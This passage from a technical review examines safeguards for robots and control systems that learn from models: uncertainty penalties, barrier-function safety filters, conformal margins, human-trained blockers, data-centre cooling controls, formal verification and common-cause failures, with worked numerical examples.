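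Uncertainty estimates have had more practical success with models that predict a robot's own movements. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025), an early version of the paper on RWM-U, describes how a four-legged robot learned to walk entirely from recorded data. The policy was trained only inside the learned model, without a physics simulator, and then worked on a physical robot.

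Li and colleagues used their version of MOPO's penalty, based on disagreement among the model's five networks, and compared policies trained with different penalty weights λ. With λ at or below 0.5, the policies earned high rewards in the model by exploiting its errors, but under the true dynamics many collided with things or could not walk. With λ at 2 or above, the policies stayed so close to familiar movements that they learned little. A value in between gave the best results.

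This is good evidence that penalizing uncertainty can make a learned model usable on a real machine. But the setting is far simpler than a kitchen. The model predicts measurements of the robot's body, and the recordings came from an expert controller that could already walk. The robot also didn't have to predict what a person would do.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to choose the right amount of caution. The policies that failed had the highest rewards inside the model, so those rewards could not reveal that λ was too small. Li and colleagues found the right range by testing policies under the true dynamics, as Rigter and colleagues did with 1R2R. Such testing is not an option for a robot that works among people.

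## Safeguards for risk-averse planning

Engineers who cannot test a planner under the true dynamics need safeguards that still work if they set its risk aversion wrongly. They can add components that each address a different failure: a dangerous action, an underestimate of uncertainty, a risk signal only weakly related to harm, or a kind of harm that nobody specified.

### Dangerous actions and safety filters

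A safety filter checks every action the planner proposes and replaces it if it could lead to a violation. Most filters rest on a control barrier function h, which gives each state a number. The number is zero or positive inside a set of safe states and negative outside it, and the set must be one that the system can always remain in. The filter permits an action only if

h(next state) ≥ ρ h(current state),

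where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the planner's action fails this test, the filter substitutes the closest action that passes.

Suppose a slow robot that can stop instantly is approaching a shelf, and h is the distance left before it enters a safety margin around the shelf. With h = 2 m and ρ = 0.8, the robot may move at most 0.4 m closer in the next step and 0.32 m in the one after. If the planner proposes moving 0.6 m in the first step, the filter cuts this to 0.4 m. After ten steps at the limit, the robot still has 0.21 m left, and it can keep moving closer without ever entering the margin.

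Distance to the obstacle does not work as h for a vehicle that needs room to brake. At 10 m/s and 5 m from an obstacle, the vehicle with weak brakes has not yet collided, but no action can prevent it. An engineer would define h as the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, v²/(2a). At 10 m/s and 11 m from the obstacle, the model's deceleration of 5 m/s² gives h = 1 m, while the real deceleration of 4.5 m/s² gives h = −0.1 m. A filter that uses the planner's model would therefore approve the plan that ends in a collision.

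Someone also has to find h, which is easy for a vehicle on a straight road but takes expert knowledge and a lot of computation for a walking robot with many joints.

### Learning a filter inside the trusted region

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent learn its own filter. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, needs only a definition of failure and some initial data. Unlike SOOPER, it does not need a backup policy. It repeats these steps:

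1. Train an ensemble of seven networks on the data so far. The states and actions for which the epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold form the trusted region.
2. Train a filter entirely in the model. The filter earns 1 for every step on which the robot is both safe and inside the trusted region. If the robot leaves either, the filter receives −100 and the rollout ends.
3. Test the filter on further simulated rollouts, and continue training until the robot no longer survives any longer.
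4. Train a control policy behind the filter, both in the model and in the real environment. The policy loses reward whenever the filter has to change its action.
5. Add the real data to the data set and start again. The trusted region grows, so the next filter can permit more.

In each state, the learned filter divides the possible actions into permitted and forbidden sets and replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. A small penalty discourages the filter from forbidding more actions than necessary. With a discount factor of 0.99, a filter that never fails collects a total discounted reward of 100. An expected total of 90 implies that the robot lasts at least 298 steps on average, but this bound holds only in the model.

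Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In one, a cart balancing a pole had to travel almost to the end of its track. In the other, a two-legged walker with 17 state variables had to move forward without falling or jumping too high. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods on both tasks, and at most one failure per seed on the cart. It earned more reward than the other safe methods on the cart and about as much as the best of them on the walker. A similar method without a filter earned the most reward on both tasks.

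The scheme depends on premise 2, that uncertainty is high where the model is wrong. Eisele and colleagues tested this premise on the cart by comparing five successive models with the true dynamics at about 420,000 state-action pairs per model. Every pair inside the trusted region had a one-step error below 0.01, and the model was also accurate well beyond that region. This is unusually direct support for the premise, but it covers only two slices of a four-dimensional state space in one training run. They report no such check for the walker, where contact with the ground makes prediction harder.

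The failure counts also exclude any failures during initial data collection, when the controllers ran without safety constraints. This stage took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million, or 8,000 full episodes, for the walker. Eisele and colleagues suggest that recorded data could replace it, but that would help only where someone has recorded that much varied behaviour. The walker's trusted region also expanded less and its performance levelled off early, so premise 5, that the remaining freedom is enough for learning, was harder to satisfy on the larger task.

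### Removing the filter after training

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter only during training in a simulator. The policy then runs without one on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, because the robot has little computing power to spare and its noisy sensors would make a filter unreliable. To prepare the policy for this, training also penalizes actions that the filter has to correct.

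They first compared the options on a simpler task, in which a simulated point had to cross an area with obstacles. Each figure is the share of 1,000 random layouts in which it reached the goal:

| Used in training | Filter on afterwards | No filter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

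A policy trained with a filter but no penalty came to depend on the filter, and without it did worse than a policy with no safety training. The penalty accounts for most of the success when policies run without a filter. Adding the filter to training with the penalty made a clear difference only when random disturbances affected the movement, where the success rate was 91.7% with both and 87.6% with the penalty alone. Even for the best policy, removing the filter raised the share of failed runs from 1.0% to 7.3%.

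On the real humanoid, the policy steered around obstacles when the operator's command would have made it walk into them, and it climbed 30 cm steps that a policy without this training failed to climb. Yang and colleagues wrote the barrier functions by hand, one for obstacles and one for the edge of the next stair. The policy learned only in simulation, so the method does not make exploration safe where no good simulator exists.

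### Understated uncertainty and conformal prediction

A filter that uses a learned model needs a margin for the model's errors, and ensembles tend to make this margin too small. Conformal prediction instead sets the margin from a record of past errors, and it can do this for any kind of model.

Suppose an engineer has compared nine predicted stopping distances with real ones, and the errors in metres, sorted by size, were 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1. If the next case resembles these nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks among all ten errors. The chance that it ranks eighth or lower is therefore 80%, and a margin of 0.9 m, the eighth error on the list, covers the next case with at least that probability. In general, for n past errors and a permitted failure rate α, the margin is the error with rank

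r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

For 95% coverage, the formula sets the margin at the tenth-smallest error, but there are only nine errors, so no finite margin is available. The engineer would need at least 19 measurements for 95% coverage, and at least 999 for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

The guarantee requires the past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An agent's own choices break this condition. A margin based on errors measured at 5 m/s, where the model with weak brakes is wrong by about 0.3 m, will be far too small if the agent then learns to drive at 10 m/s, where the model is wrong by 1.1 m. A planner's search also makes the margin unreliable, even at a constant speed. Among 300 candidate plans, about 15 have errors beyond a 95% margin, and the planner favours any of these that look safer than they are.

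An adaptive version adjusts the margin as the agent goes along. It keeps a working failure rate α_k and updates it after each step:

α_{k+1} = α_k + δ(α − e_k),

where e_k is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and δ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.098, which widens the margin, and it takes 49 successes to undo this. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches α even when the data change. But the method reacts only after a miss, and the first miss may be the crash.

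*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this margin with a barrier function. In a control-affine model, an action's effect on the next state is proportional to its size, so doubling a motor's force doubles its effect. Many robots obey such equations, and this structure lets the filter find the closest safe action in under half a millisecond. Zhou and colleagues also apply the margin to errors in the predicted barrier condition rather than in the whole state, so it measures the errors that matter for safety.

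They ran 100 simulated experiments on each of two systems and counted a run as safe if the system never left the safe set during training:

| Filter | Cart with a pole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Barrier function without a margin | 19% | 0% |
| Barrier function with an adaptive margin | 100% | 98% |

The margin clearly reduced violations, although those without it were mostly small. Two failures in 100 quadrotor runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%. The theorem limits the failure rate to 2% per step, not per run. If failures were independent, that limit would allow at least one failure in 87% of 100-step runs, so the results are better than the theorem guarantees.

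The agents in these tests also started with the correct physical formulas and had to learn only the effects of either wrong masses and dimensions or a smooth wind. Zhou and colleagues leave tests on real robots to future work.

### Testing the risk signal and the planner

Better calibration does not help if the planner penalises the wrong quantity. In *Learning from World Feedback*, for example, penalising ensemble disagreement did not reduce collisions. Engineers could find a mismatch between the penalty and actual harm before deployment if they have records of that harm.

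Suppose a team has 10,000 recorded steps, 20 of which came just before a collision. They can compute the risk signal for every step and check how many of those 20 are among the 500 steps with the highest values. If the signal were unrelated to collisions, the average would be one, so a signal that gets two or three is hardly worth using. The signal should also do better than a simple rule, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. A collision predictor trained on outcomes needs the same test, using collisions left out of its training data.

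The planner needs its own test because its search finds errors that a random sample of predictions misses. Engineers can have the planner choose plans using the model, carry out those plans where damage is acceptable, and compare the predicted and actual harm. They should include conditions missing from the training data, such as full braking at 20 m/s, and repeat the test with a longer search. A round-trip check can flag some suspicious plans without running them, but it cannot show what the robot would do.

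Some faults can be detected without an accident. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent from DeepMind and Google that learned to run the cooling plants of large buildings. Because its first data came from a rule-based controller that rarely varied its actions, the model often learned to predict from the state alone. Its prediction error was low, but a planner could not use the model to compare actions.

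The team caught this with unit tests, which are small checks with a known answer. One test raised or lowered a chiller's temperature setting by half a degree Fahrenheit and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change engineers expected. A network with separate branches and inputs for different predictions passed more of these tests than a standard one. Someone must already know the right answer to write such a test, so these tests protect against known mistakes about familiar equipment.

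### Harm that only people recognise

Filters and tests need a written definition of harm. When nobody can write one, a person can watch the agent and block actions that look dangerous.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested human oversight in three Atari games, treating certain events as catastrophes. For 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked dangerous actions. A neural network called the blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over at normal speed. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent caused no catastrophes, compared with more than 10,000 for an agent without oversight. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, the death rate fell by a factor of 50 but not to zero, because the agent found situations that the blocker misjudged.

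Blocking catastrophic actions worked better than only penalizing them. Agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but could still cause them never stopped causing them. In Pong, the agent kept forgetting the penalty for entering the forbidden zone until it entered again.

All the catastrophes in these games were avoidable at the last moment. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, used a learned model to deal with dangers that call for earlier action:

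1. A person labels recorded states as catastrophic or not, and an ensemble of four blockers learns to imitate the labels.
2. Before each action, the agent simulates its current policy several steps ahead in its dynamics models.
3. The blockers estimate the probability of catastrophe at each simulated step.
4. If the highest estimate exceeds a threshold, a planner searches for a safer action to take instead.

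One test used a puck that needs 13 steps to stop from full speed. A blocker that judged only the current action intervened too late, while the version with rollouts had almost no catastrophes. Rollouts greatly reduced catastrophes across five simulated tasks. They had to be long enough to reveal the danger in time, but extending them further helped little.

The labelling took three to five hours. Each label took only about 0.1 seconds because the person just had to say whether the agent had touched an obstacle. The blockers also needed many bad examples, so Xu and colleagues sometimes started the agent beside an obstacle and hid the penalties that would have taught it to stay away. That was harmless in a simulator, but training a blocker for a real robot would require accident records or a person who labels dangers before they happen.

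The main limit on human oversight is how much time people can spend supervising. Even at 0.1 seconds per step, labelling the 4 million initial steps of Dyna-SAuR's walker would take 111 hours. Saunders and colleagues estimated that their method would need years of human time for some Atari games. People may also react too slowly. If a person takes one second to react, a vehicle at 10 m/s travels 10 m before it begins to brake. Slowing the vehicle gives the person more time but also slows learning.

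The review *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that human intervention guarantees zero violations only if the person always provides the right action, and that a learned substitute for the person must also be reliable. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), current systems for training real robots still generally rely on the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper's method gives these tasks to a second learning agent and keeps human takeover as a last resort.

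### Cooling Google's data centres

From 2016, an AI system recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and operators applied them by hand. The operators found that this took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system's successor, which controls the equipment directly.

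Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against a list of limits that the operators wrote. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it again against its own limits. If the AI breaks a limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time, and the conventional on-site rules then take over. Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. The energy savings still rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months.

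Luo and colleagues give more detail about a similar algorithm, which they tested for three months at each of two sites, a university and a building with shops and flats. At every step, the agent samples 100,000 actions that satisfy all the fixed limits on its settings. An ensemble predicts the energy use of each action and 24 quantities that must stay within bounds, such as water temperatures. For an upper bound, the agent discards an action if

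predicted value + α × disagreement of the ensemble > limit.

If water must stay below 8 °C and α is 1, a prediction of 7.6 °C passes when the disagreement is 0.3 °C but fails when it is 0.5 °C. Among the actions that pass, the agent usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use after adding a similar penalty for disagreement. When it occasionally explores, it favours actions with more disagreement about energy use but still penalises disagreement when checking limits, much like ActSafe and SOOPER.

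The agent used 9% less energy than the existing controller at one site and 13% less at the other. It stayed within the predicted limits most of the time, about as often as the existing controller. Luo and colleagues state that only the limits on the agent's own settings are certain to hold, while those on temperatures and other outcomes hold if the prediction model is correct.

These are good examples of cautious control with a learned model outside a laboratory, but the conditions were favourable. The equipment changes slowly, a tested controller was always ready to take over, and a small violation did little damage. Gamble and Gao don't report how many violations occurred or how often operators took over, so it is unclear which of the data-centre safeguards mattered.

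### Proof against a world model

Because tests cannot cover every situation, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research agenda based on mathematical proofs, which can cover every case that a model describes. The approach combines a world model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

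For the braking vehicle, the specification could require that it never touch an obstacle, and the verifier could prove this for every speed and distance the controller permits. But if the world model uses a deceleration of 5 m/s² and the vehicle actually brakes more slowly, it can still crash even though the proof is valid. A stronger theorem prover would not find the mistake, because it is in the world model, not the proof.

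Critics focus on this gap between the model and the world. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has models of the physical world detailed enough to prove much about the most serious threats from AI. Saunders and colleagues had similarly argued that people are too hard to simulate accurately for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

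Supporters can reply that a world model does not have to be exact. A model that allows any deceleration between 4 and 6 m/s² includes the real vehicle, so a safety proof for the whole range would cover it. The agenda also accepts guarantees that limit the probability of harm without ruling it out. The difficulty is then to choose a range that is certain to include the real behavior but narrow enough that the robot can still act, which returns to premises 4 and 5.

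The agenda is still far from realised for AI systems that act in complex environments. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded a programme on it called Safeguarded AI. Existing methods with rigorous guarantees generally need a known model or a known set of safe states, as Eisele and colleagues point out, and they require too much computation as the number of state variables grows.

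Other methods check safety only approximately, using a learned model. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) count how often each action has led to each state and use the counts to estimate the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps. They also estimate the standard deviation of this risk and apply Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution. It implies that the true risk exceeds the estimate by k standard deviations with probability at most 1/(1 + k²), so a 95% confidence bound is 4.36 standard deviations above the estimate.

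The warehouse robot's five estimates have a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.046, so the same calculation would give an upper bound of 0.23 for the crash probability on the short route. The bound's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the mean and standard deviation, and Mitta and colleagues approximate both. They also assume a finite number of states and an agent that can see nearby dangers.

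### Safeguards that share one model

Safeguards that share a dynamics model can offer much less protection than independent ones, because one model error can make them all fail together. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, only 1 dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. But if an error in the shared model makes all three miss in 5% of dangerous cases, about 5% of dangerous actions get through, 50 times as many, even if each safeguard still misses only 10% overall. Adding a fourth safeguard that uses the same model would hardly reduce that share.

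One wrong number can disable several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For the vehicle approaching an obstacle at 10 m/s, that number is the predicted deceleration of 5 m/s², which puts the planned stopping point 1 m short of the obstacle. The barrier function also classifies the plan as safe, and a conformal margin of 0.3 m, measured at a speed of 5 m/s, still leaves 0.7 m to spare. A blocker like Xu and colleagues' would detect no collision in the rollout, and a formal proof would confirm that the plan is safe in the model.

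| Safeguard | Where it depends on the planner's model | What it adds from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Filter of Eisele and colleagues | Everywhere | A definition of failure |
| Filter of Zhou and colleagues | Predicting the next state | A hand-written barrier and measured errors |
| Blocker of Xu and colleagues | Looking ahead | Human labels |
| Predicted limits of Luo and colleagues | Everywhere | Limits set by engineers |
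| Local checks in Google's data centres | Not described as using it | Separate limits and control rules |

A fixed speed limit of 9 m/s would have prevented the collision, because the vehicle can stop from that speed in 9 m even with weak brakes. The limit works because it does not depend on the predicted deceleration. An engineer could base it on a brake test instead.

A second network is an independent safeguard only if it learns from a different source of data, such as another robot or direct measurements of friction and braking. Every network trained on the faulty positions in the Wall data set could learn the same mistake.

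Sensors can also be a common cause of failure. Luo and colleagues found that the temperature sensors in their buildings drifted over time. If a planner and a fixed temperature limit both use a sensor that reads 2 °C too low, both will accept water that is too warm. An independent limit needs its own sensor and must be able to stop the equipment without going through the planner's software. A human supervisor also loses independence if the screen shows only the model's predictions.

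Engineers can measure how often safeguards fail together by running all of them on the same dangerous cases and counting the cases they all miss. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of dangerous cases get past every safeguard, they would need to test 299 cases and have at least one safeguard catch each. The cases would have to include model and sensor faults, because testing each safeguard separately with a correct model cannot reveal a shared weakness.

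A safeguard that doesn't depend on the model can be needlessly restrictive when the model is correct. If the vehicle's brakes really did provide 5 m/s², it could stop within 11 m from 10.4 m/s, but the fixed limit would still hold it to 9 m/s.
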